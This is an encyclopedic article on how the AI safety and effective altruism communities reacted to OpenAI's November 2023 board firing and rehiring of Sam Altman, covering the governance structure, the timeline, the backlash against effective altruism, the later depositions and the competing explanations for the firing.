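# Reactions to OpenAI's 2023 board crisis in the AI safety and effective altruism communities

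## The firing, the return and the groups that reacted

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board. Two of those four had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Reducing catastrophic risk from AI is the top priority for many of its members. Much of the technology industry therefore attributed the firing to the movement and saw the board's defeat as a judgement on anyone who worries about dangerous AI.

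People still disagree about why the board fired Altman and whether a nonprofit board can govern a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models). Both questions came before a jury in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. In May, lawyers played the jury sworn testimony from two of the directors.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders, including Altman and Musk, had also considered a government project and an ordinary startup. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, they saw no feasible way to get a government project, and they did not want a single for-profit company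 to hold such a powerful technology.

Donations could not cover the cost of training large models, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and a further $10 billion in 2023.

*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), describes how control ran through OpenAI's chain of companies. The nonprofit owned a small management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which ran two businesses. One was OpenAI LP, a partnership in which employees and outside investors held stakes. The other was OpenAI LLC, in which the partnership held a majority stake and Microsoft a minority stake. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled every company in the chain, including the one Microsoft had invested in.

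Investors in OpenAI accepted unusual terms. It was called a "capped-profit" company because it capped their profit at up to 100 times the original investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI also advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) takes the remaining terms from OpenAI's website. Directors had to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Most had to be independent, and those who were could hold no equity. The board alone would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover technology past that point.

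Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. Confino (2023) wrote in the week of the firing that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was backing OpenAI with billions of dollars but could not tell it what to do. Under the bylaws, a majority of the directors could remove any other director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting.

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this design when she joined because it would help OpenAI resist pressure from investors. The Mendocino Voice (2026), reporting on her testimony, noted that the design had a practical weakness because the board depended on the company's leaders to keep it informed.

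The arrangement lasted until October 2025. Since then the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. At the changeover, the foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### The six directors

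OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left that year and their seats were still empty in November. Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, left in March to avoid conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's companies, left the same month, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president.

Three of the six remaining directors worked for OpenAI. They were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who co-led a team studying how people could keep control of AI far more capable than they are. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security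 and Emerging Technology, who had joined in 2021. These three needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever provided it.

Toner and McCauley are the two directors with ties to effective altruism. Toner's come through Open Philanthropy, a foundation devoted to the movement's ideas, which gave OpenAI $30 million in its early years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, when he resigned because his wife was helping to found a rival lab, Anthropic. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* recounts that his seat went to Toner, a former member of his staff. Open Philanthropy had also funded the creation of her Georgetown centre with a $55 million grant.

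McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that incubates effective altruism projects and received more than $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Both women also advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. D'Angelo, by contrast, had never explicitly identified with the movement, according to a passage by the blogger Scott Alexander quoted on the wiki page *Tasha McCauley*.

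### From 17 to 22 November

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, learned on Thursday night of the decision to fire Altman. The directors told him on a video call on Friday 17 November. Brockman, the board's chairman, was not on the call. Microsoft had one minute's warning of the public announcement, according to a timeline that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compiled in *OpenAI* over the following days.

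In that announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the board removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in doing their job. The directors gave no example. They named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though they wanted him to stay as president. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), three senior researchers left the same night: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Szymon Sidor; and Aleksander Madry, whose team evaluated potential risks from AI.

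Sutskever told people who were calling the decision a coup that he understood why they chose the word but disagreed with it, because this was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". He conceded that removing a chief executive in this way was not ideal.

Over the weekend Altman's supporters pressed the directors to bring him back, and twice gave them a five o'clock deadline to resign. Reporters heard that the directors had agreed in principle to resign. The talks then stalled over who would replace them and whether they had to issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup". While he was out of office, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange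 became an exhibit at the 2026 trial and, as Fortune (2026) noted, a popular internet joke.

Murati wanted to rehire Altman and Brockman. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear had publicly argued for slowing AI development, and he put the probability that AI would destroy humanity between 5% and 50%.

Nadella responded within hours, announcing shortly before 3 a.m. on Monday, New York time, that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, along with colleagues from OpenAI. At 8:15 a.m., Sutskever, a board member, broke with the board. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X, promising to do everything he could to reunite the company. By mid-morning he was threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever,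 the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

He made that threat by signing a letter from OpenAI's staff. The signatories wrote that the directors were not competent to oversee the company and had never supplied written evidence for their allegations. They also accused the directors of telling executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". They demanded that the whole board resign, that two new lead independent directors take over, and that Altman and Brockman return. They suggested Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as the new directors. If the board did not meet these demands, they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.

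Published counts of the signatures on the employees' letter differ because people kept signing throughout Monday. The first version had 505. Axios' *OpenAI's drama has two likely endings. Microsoft will like either one* (2023) gives roughly 745 out of about 770 employees, or 97%, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 by the end of the day. Murati's name came first and Sutskever's twelfth. Even the two leaders of the team on controlling advanced AI, Sutskever and Jan Leike, publicly called on the board to resign.

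In interviews on Monday, Nadella said he could accept Altman either joining Microsoft or returning to an independent OpenAI. He told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and wanted changes to OpenAI's governance in either case.

Late on Tuesday, 21 November, in San Francisco (22 November on the East Coast), OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board. Shear had held the post for about two days. Taylor became chairman of the new board, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined it, and D'Angelo kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. In testimony reported in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Toner described the days after the firing as "chaotic".

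Altman had to make concessions too. He and Brockman got their jobs back but not their seats on the board, and Altman accepted an investigation by an outside law firm. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation had finished.

### Effective altruism, AI safety and e/acc

Effective altruists try to do the most good with each donated dollar, which often leads them to causes that other donors neglect. One such cause was research on the long-term dangers of AI, which they were funding well before ChatGPT existed. Part of their reason is longtermism, a view common in the movement that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today, which would make human extinction an almost unlimited loss. The money came largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was also supporting a fellowship programme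 that paid the salaries of AI policy staff in the US Congress. Critics could therefore point to the movement's real influence in Washington as well as on OpenAI's board.

Effective altruism's reputation was already poor. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its most famous adherents and a major donor, had set out to get rich as fast as possible so that he could give the money away. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and he was found to have defrauded its customers of billions of dollars. Most effective altruists had nothing to do with FTX, but Bankman-Fried had used the movement's own reasoning to justify his pursuit of wealth. Platformer concluded that effective altruism, taken to that extreme, "can create harmful incentives". When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman a year later, outsiders had a recent precedent for believing that people with grand aims and ties to EA had wrecked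 a valuable company.

The AI safety community is made up of researchers, funders and writers who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It shares money, people and group houses with effective altruism (EA). It also draws on the rationalists, an older subculture around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will destroy humanity unless people first learn to align it with human values. People can share this fear without belonging to either movement. Sutskever expected AGI soon and was, in Zvi's description, "very concerned about AI existential risk", but the board members with known links to EA were Toner and McCauley. Altman had also told Congress that he took the danger seriously, and had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

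Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose followers want AI built as fast as possible and oppose most restraints on it. The name is a pun on effective altruism. A blogger who called himself Beff Jezos began outlining the philosophy in the summer of 2022, and Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* traces the movement's grander claims to a contested physics theory that the universe favours forms of matter that use up energy quickly. Verdon concluded that humanity's purpose is to consume ever more energy and spread to the stars, with capitalism and then AGI as the means. Many supporters ignore the cosmology and simply dislike regulation. The movement's supporters include prominent investors such as Marc Andreessen, but in 2023 it had no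 foundations or regular conferences and existed mostly as posts and memes on X. Followers call people who fear an AI catastrophe "doomers" and people who want to slow development "decels".

Accelerationists speak venomously about effective altruists, and Verdon has repeatedly called EA a "death cult". But both groups expect AI to transform the world within decades, and both reason about enormous amounts of future value. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former rationalist who now criticises both groups, told Dodds that their quarrel is "a family dispute" and that it draws attention away from discrimination by AI systems and the harm they do to the environment.

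## The backlash against effective altruism and the replies to it

Accelerationists blamed effective altruism within a day of the firing, when the board had said publicly only that Altman had not been candid with it. On the afternoon of Saturday 18 November, Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on X. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reported that he also reposted a thread that traced back to Matt Parlmer, the founder of General Fabrication. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt" and that everyone was now ready to shut them out of polite company. Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, replied that this had always been their plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He urged his followers to make sure their own boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined".

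David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of Musk, proposed bringing Altman back, appointing a board of "founders and investors who have skin in the game", and turning the nonprofit into an ordinary corporation, with shares for Musk in return for his early donations of $40 million or more. This plan would have ended nonprofit control whatever the directors believed, so Sacks was objecting to OpenAI's structure as much as to effective altruism.

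Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". Roberts (2023) quoted him in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* and predicted that the episode would make the movement even less popular, but added that nobody could yet say how much the movement had contributed to it.

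Critics accused effective altruists of plotting the firing, of being too inexperienced to sit on a board, and of holding beliefs that allowed them to wreck a valuable company.

### Whether effective altruists plotted the firing

The news site Semafor wrote that three of OpenAI's six directors had "deep ties" to effective altruism: Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. In Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found the evidence for D'Angelo's ties weak. D'Angelo had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, but none of the long-time effective altruists Lovely asked considered D'Angelo part of the movement. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Toner's name had appeared 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's not at all.

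Semafor also described Sutskever's views on AI as generally sympathetic to effective altruism. Lovely replied that the same could be said of Alan Turing, who also worried about superintelligent machines. He also disputed OpenAI's claim, made before the firing, that none of its directors were effective altruists, because Toner and McCauley plainly had deep ties to the movement.

OpenAI's leaders had reason to downplay ties to effective altruism. The Wall Street Journal reported that days before the firing, executives were discussing in a Slack channel how to rid the company of its association with the movement.

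Two of the six directors could not fire anyone on their own, and later evidence suggests that Sutskever instigated the firing. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, he testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became true only after the departures of 2023. He also wrote the memo making the case against Altman, using screenshots from Murati. Daniel Eth, an AI governance researcher, concluded that the firing was "overwhelmingly an Ilya & Mira led effort" and that effective altruism had become the scapegoat for it.

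Zvi quoted Eth in November 2025 and went further, calling the scapegoating a "brilliant response" that obscured Altman's own conduct. That suggests a strategy, but Andreessen, Parlmer and Verdon did not work for OpenAI and had long-standing reasons of their own to blame effective altruists.

Verdon was right that effective altruists had sought influence at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's grant had brought it a board seat. Scott Alexander, defending the movement at the end of November 2023, listed among its achievements two seats on OpenAI's board and control of the company "for one wild weekend". But the grant was public, and it does not show that anyone outside the board helped fire Altman years later.

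### The merger talks with Anthropic

Sutskever's deposition also provided the most suggestive evidence for the plot theory. He testified that over the weekend after the firing, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He learned of the proposal from Toner on a board call. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei. They were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner was the most supportive.

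During Sutskever's deposition, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked about Toner's link to Anthropic through Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questions were irrelevant. OpenAI was defending itself and Altman against Musk, so it stood to gain if the directors who had fired Altman looked partial to a competitor.

Toner publicly disputed Sutskever's account as soon as the transcript came out, writing, "This part is false." She denied that she had made the call with Anthropic happen and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, which printed her statement, reported that Sutskever had identified her as the person who suggested the merger. In the transcript, Sutskever was less definite, saying he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached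 her.

Sutskever and Toner both gave evidence again at the trial in 2026. Sutskever confirmed that the directors had met Anthropic about a merger, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty* (2026). Toner testified that she had thought having Dario Amodei run OpenAI was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, which cites The Verge's coverage. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a weak source because it is a machine-written summary of another news report, adds that OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign at the time and that Murati no longer wanted to be interim chief executive.

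Toner's two statements are compatible, since a director can think an option worth considering without supporting it. Who arranged the call is still disputed, but Sutskever dated the proposal to the Saturday or Sunday after the board fired Altman. He had wanted Altman out for a year, and he opposed the merger. These facts fit a board looking for a way out of a crisis better than a plan to hand OpenAI to Anthropic. The family link is still a potential conflict of interest for Toner.

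### Whether the directors were incompetent

Semafor also accused effective altruism of a "strange detachment from practical expertise" and described its followers as "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". There is strong evidence that this board lacked such expertise, much of it from Sutskever, who voted with the majority. He testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". He had not checked what Murati told him with several of the people named in his memo because "it didn't occur to me". Nadella, testifying at the trial, called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city".

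It is harder to show that effective altruism caused the directors' inexperience. Lovely agreed that they had carried out the firing badly, but pointed out that half of those who voted to fire Altman were executives at multibillion-dollar companies they had cofounded. He thought it a stretch to say that Toner and McCauley had passed their insularity on to D'Angelo and Sutskever. He did accept a milder criticism, that the movement would benefit from more respect for experience and had put too much faith in heroic individuals and too little in building institutions.

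Many effective altruists were harsher than Lovely. On the EA Forum that weekend, one commenter wrote that the directors had "taken a shot without any ammunition" and not realised that the other side could shoot back. Another called the crisis "another SBF situation", in which effective altruists gained control of billions of dollars and behaved irresponsibly. Others replied that Sutskever had probably started it, and that the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its valuation.

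The lasting complaint was about the board's silence. A commenter who had talked to a couple of OpenAI employees was fairly convinced that they knew no more than everyone else and that their demand for reasons was sincere. The commenter suspected that the directors had felt overwhelmed and followed lawyers' advice to keep quiet. Zvi blamed Murati and Sutskever as well as the board. He said the two had set the firing in motion and then refused to tell employees what had upset them. He argued that the firing would have succeeded if they and the board had explained themselves from the start.

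### Whether the creed excuses destroying value

Andrew Orlowski made the harshest version of the third accusation in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023), published in the online magazine Spiked. He described a "mad, apocalyptic ideology" whose enthusiasts made up OpenAI's board and could "nuke the firm completely" if it strayed from the movement's principles. Orlowski was wrong about the board's membership, and he confused effective altruism with OpenAI's charter, which Altman and his cofounders had adopted. But Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission gave critics an easy target.

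Both Altman and his opponents used effective altruist language. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman and Sutskever had both paid lip service to the movement's principles, and called the dispute an "EA vs. EA showdown" that the people more interested in business had won.

The firing put money at risk by derailing a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But the $80 billion Armstrong cited did not vanish, and by May 2026 Sutskever's stake alone was worth about $7 billion. Investors' holdings kept their value partly because the board gave in, so the company's recovery does not show that the firing was safe.

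Alexander answered the attack on the movement's beliefs by pointing to its record. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, he estimated that it had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and was saving roughly 50,000 more each year. He compared this with a combined 44,000 deaths from the September 11 attacks and from a year of gun violence, AIDS and melanoma in America. He complained that people ignored this record because they cared more about "boardroom drama" than about deaths in poor countries. He considered FTX and OpenAI comparatively minor failures and doubted that they outweighed saving even one life.

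In a comment on Pablo (2023), the EA Forum post that linked to the essay, AI forecaster Eli Lifland objected on 1 December 2023 that this argument fails on the movement's own terms. Many leading effective altruists care most about preventing human extinction. The world has about eight billion people, so even ignoring future generations, saving 200,000 lives is equivalent to cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.0025%. Altman's firing could easily have changed the risk by more than that, and Lifland thought it was still unclear in which direction. He also pointed out that AI safety researchers disagree about some of the achievements on Alexander's list, such as helping to found Anthropic. Lifland believed the movement had probably done more good than harm, but he did not think Alexander had shown it.

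Ben West replied that Alexander was reasoning from his critics' premises, not from those of people who put extinction first. Lifland accepted that the essay was aimed at outsiders, but said that its title suggested a broader argument and that people who did put extinction first were sharing it without any caveat. The exchange also shows why outsiders worry about this kind of reasoning. If a tiny change in the risk of extinction outweighs 200,000 lives, it can also outweigh an $86 billion company, and nobody can measure such a change. That is a reason to distrust confident decisions made on these grounds, but it isn't evidence that the directors fired Altman for such reasons.

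Molly White, a writer and critic of the technology industry, rejected both effective altruism and effective accelerationism in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. She argued that each lets followers justify almost anything and gives a philosophical gloss to the pursuit of wealth. Her examples included a manor in Oxford that effective altruists bought for £15 million to host conferences, and Andreessen's three mansions in Malibu. She acknowledged that some effective altruists live modestly and give away much of their income. Like Torres, she thought the contest between the two movements drew attention away from people AI was already harming, such as poorly paid data workers and artists, and from researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had spent years studying those harms.

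### What effective altruists and safety researchers concluded

In a later essay, Alexander argued that critics had drawn opposite lessons from the movement's two biggest scandals. After FTX, they told effective altruists to denounce a deceptive chief executive even without conclusive proof, to insist on strong boards, and to say nothing in a scandal until a lawyer approved. After OpenAI, they told them never to accuse a chief executive without conclusive proof, to beware of strong boards, and to give their side of the story at once. Alexander advised changing one's mind only a little after any single event, however dramatic, because someone who learned as much as possible from each disaster would replace one mistake with the opposite one. One forum member agreed with his general point but thought he had caricatured the critics.

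Alexander's pairing applies better to the question of how much proof a board needs before it acts than to the board's silence, because a board can wait for strong evidence and still explain its decision afterwards.

EA Forum members argued about how the movement should pursue power. One commenter described its whole relationship with OpenAI as an attempt to play politics. In this account, effective altruists gave Altman money and credibility in return for a board seat without good reason to trust him, mostly avoided criticising him, and then fired him without warning. The commenter was unsure whether they should "play politics harder/better", be more principled, or do both, and added that they had perhaps done as well as anyone could expect from a weak position. Another member suggested that they stop trying to influence companies from inside and oppose them openly, which might win over a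 public already nervous about AI.

Others thought the lesson depended on whether today's methods will soon produce AGI. If they will, the movement's mistake was to help OpenAI at all. Otherwise, it was to let AI safety dominate the movement's reputation, so that a boardroom fight also damaged its work on malaria and animal welfare. The forum never settled the matter because more facts about the firing would not have resolved a disagreement about how close AGI is.

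Safety researchers were also divided, though often because they were judging different things. Leike had joined the calls for the board to resign. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety work, drew a lesson about voluntary governance that week and noted that traders in a prediction market expected the episode to worsen AI risk.

The most prominent endorsement came from Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever. At a press conference in October 2024, after winning the Nobel Prize in physics, he said he was "particularly proud" that one of his students had fired Altman, as ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment* reported. Hinton was praising the decision, not how the board carried it out. Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part within three days of the firing.

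Sutskever's deposition reopened the argument in November 2025. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, found it troubling that someone spending trillions of dollars to transform society had "a huge lying problem". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, replied to such criticism that history would show Altman to be "no more flawed than anyone" and more virtuous than most. Achiam worked for Altman, but he had recently criticised OpenAI's legal tactics in public, which makes his defence harder to dismiss as loyalty. Zvi thought the testimony contradicted Achiam, but he still preferred Altman to a typical replacement. He also thought the directors had acted badly, though they had very good reasons to act.

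### Whether the backlash lasted

Hostility to effective altruism outlived the crisis. Two years later, OpenAI's lawyer was still raising the Karnofsky connection in sworn testimony, and Zvi wrote soon afterwards that the scapegoating "continues to this day". In August 2026 the technology publication Pirate Wires (2026) attacked effective altruism as a movement that asks Americans "to care less about america". These are the views of committed opponents and of a company in litigation, so they do not show how common the hostility is.

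Parlmer's prediction that nobody would listen to "doomers" for a long time has fared badly. The same Pirate Wires article reported that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement in July 2026 urging the White House to slow their companies down. It also estimated that well over $100 billion in shares pledged to philanthropy could become available once the big AI companies go public, and predicted that much of the money would go to effective altruist causes. OpenAI's staff had rallied behind Altman in 2023, but *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that employees' political donations were closer to Anthropic's positions than to those of their own bosses.

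## Whether the firing was a clash between safety and commerce

Accelerationists assumed that OpenAI's directors fired Altman because they feared the technology he was selling. Others think that he and the directors were fighting for control of the board, or that the directors could no longer believe what he told them.

### The competing explanations

Three days after the firing, Platformer made the case that it was a clash between safety and commerce, based on how OpenAI had changed. OpenAI began as a research project that was never meant to compete on speed, but it launched ChatGPT largely for fear that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot first. At a conference in early November 2023, it announced custom chatbots, a first step towards AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Safety researchers worry about agents, and the announcement reportedly infuriated Sutskever. Altman was also seeking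 billions of dollars for a new company to make AI chips, which could speed up the whole field. The directors' duty was to put safe development ahead of money, so on this view they did their job by firing him. Sutskever encouraged this reading by telling staff that the firing was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity".

Zvi, writing in the week of the firing, thought the firing was a fight over who would control OpenAI, set off by an academic paper. Toner had published the paper, *Decoding Intentions*, with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels in October 2023. It discussed costly signals, which are actions that make a promise believable because they require a sacrifice. *Decoding Intentions* blamed ChatGPT for starting a race and compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot until after ChatGPT appeared. Zvi considered the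 paper too obscure to do any harm.

Altman told colleagues in an email, reported by The New York Times, that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper and that it was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis, though she later apologised to the board for not foreseeing how people might read it.

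According to The New Yorker in December 2023, Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. When they compared notes, some felt he had falsely told them their colleagues wanted her gone. A person familiar with Altman's view said he admitted he had been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone. Zvi believed that Altman would next have filled the board with his allies, and that the directors fired him to prevent it.

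The remaining explanation, which the board gave at the time, is that Altman was not candid with it. The directors depended on him for information, so if they could not rely on him, they could not tell whether the company was keeping to its mission, whatever he thought about safety. This would also explain why they never named a single decisive offence, since many small untruths can destroy trust even if none would justify a firing alone. The alleged lies about Toner support both this explanation and Zvi's.

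### How the votes fell

Firing Altman took four of the board's six votes, so the three independent directors could not do it without Sutskever. Removing Toner also took four votes. Even with Sutskever's support, Altman had only three, so he needed one of the other independent directors or her resignation. If she left and nobody replaced her, three votes would be a majority of the remaining five, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could then have chosen new directors without anyone else's consent.

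Altman had reason to think Sutskever would help. In his sworn testimony of October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever recalled finding it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper. He discussed Toner's departure with Altman and at one point supported it, but within weeks he voted with her to fire Altman.

Some of Zvi's readers asked why four directors who held a majority needed to act so suddenly. They could have kept Toner, filled the empty seats with people they trusted, or called a full meeting and let Altman answer. Zvi replied that Altman would have remained chief executive and might have retaliated. The majority was also fragile. Sutskever testified that he kept his case from Altman because "he would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear".

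Sutskever changed sides three days after the firing. The original six directors were then split three to three, so a new vote among them would not have fired Altman. But the board had already removed Altman and Brockman as directors, so the three independent directors still outnumbered Sutskever. They gave up this majority after losing the staff's support.

### Early denials and the Q* report

OpenAI's managers denied that safety was the cause. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees on Saturday that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. On Sunday night Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that "their reasoning was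 completely different from that".

Shear's statement carries more weight than Lightcap's because the board had just appointed him and he was worried about AI. But Zvi reported that Shear could not get a full explanation from the directors and threatened to leave if they did not give him one. Shear's wording also did not rule out a general loss of confidence in how Altman handled safety.

On 22 November, Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI saw a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") as a possible breakthrough towards AGI. The system could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild, and staff had raised concerns about it with the board shortly before the firing. This was the most dramatic version of the safety explanation, in which the directors acted to stop a dangerous discovery, but the directors who later explained their decision gave other reasons, and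 the law firm that investigated the firing found that product safety had not been the motive.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the outside investigation that Altman had accepted. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024.

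WilmerHale concluded that the old board's announcement had accurately described its reasons for firing Altman. It found that the board had acted because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. The board had expected his removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale faulted the board for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

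The summary says in a single sentence that the directors acted within their "broad discretion" when they fired Altman and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman's supporters could point to the second finding, but it means only that the directors were not obliged to fire him.

The review is the best single piece of evidence against the view that the directors fired Altman for moving too fast. It is much less useful for judging whether he deserved their distrust, because the summary does not describe any statement or action that caused it. The new board had also rehired Altman before commissioning the review and needed the matter closed. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, the new directors in charge of the review, but that he could not assess the investigation itself.

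### Toner's account and Sutskever's memo

In May 2024, Toner became the first of the directors to explain the firing in detail. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She added that two executives had told the board of "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots of him "lying and being manipulative in different situations". Altman said he had held the fund in his own name because it saved paperwork.

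Sutskever explained in his deposition how the three independent directors got Murati's screenshots. After he had discussed Altman with them, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He replied with a 52-page memo, which he sent only to those directors and set to disappear after they read it. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

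The memo was a weak basis for so large a decision, because Sutskever "fully believed" what Murati told him. One passage said that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. The memo suggested other people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but he answered no when asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view.

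Sutskever also had a personal grievance. Bloomberg reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and one section of the memo accused Altman of telling Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, then the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, so neither this grievance nor the dispute over Toner's paper can have been the origin of his distrust. They better explain the timing. The board departures that made a firing feasible were over by July, so something else has to explain the delay until November, and both quarrels happened during that period.

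### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an 18,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on Sutskever's memos and, as Tech Brew reported, on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei had kept while at OpenAI. Sutskever and Amodei had separately concluded that Altman was the company's problem.

Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither set of documents "contains a smoking gun". Zvi quoted their examples in *OpenAI #16*. Altman had allegedly offered two people the same job, told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream, and misled colleagues about safety requirements. Zvi, a long-standing critic of Altman, thought the article was mostly fair but written to make Altman look suspicious. Any one of the examples might seem minor, but he agreed that the pattern was what mattered.

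The article also gave the control explanation some new support. Years earlier, Altman had privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to resign if they both asked him to, and the board was alarmed when it found out. Altman disputed parts of this account, but all three men confirmed that the pact had existed. The directors had reason to resent it, since choosing the chief executive was their most important power.

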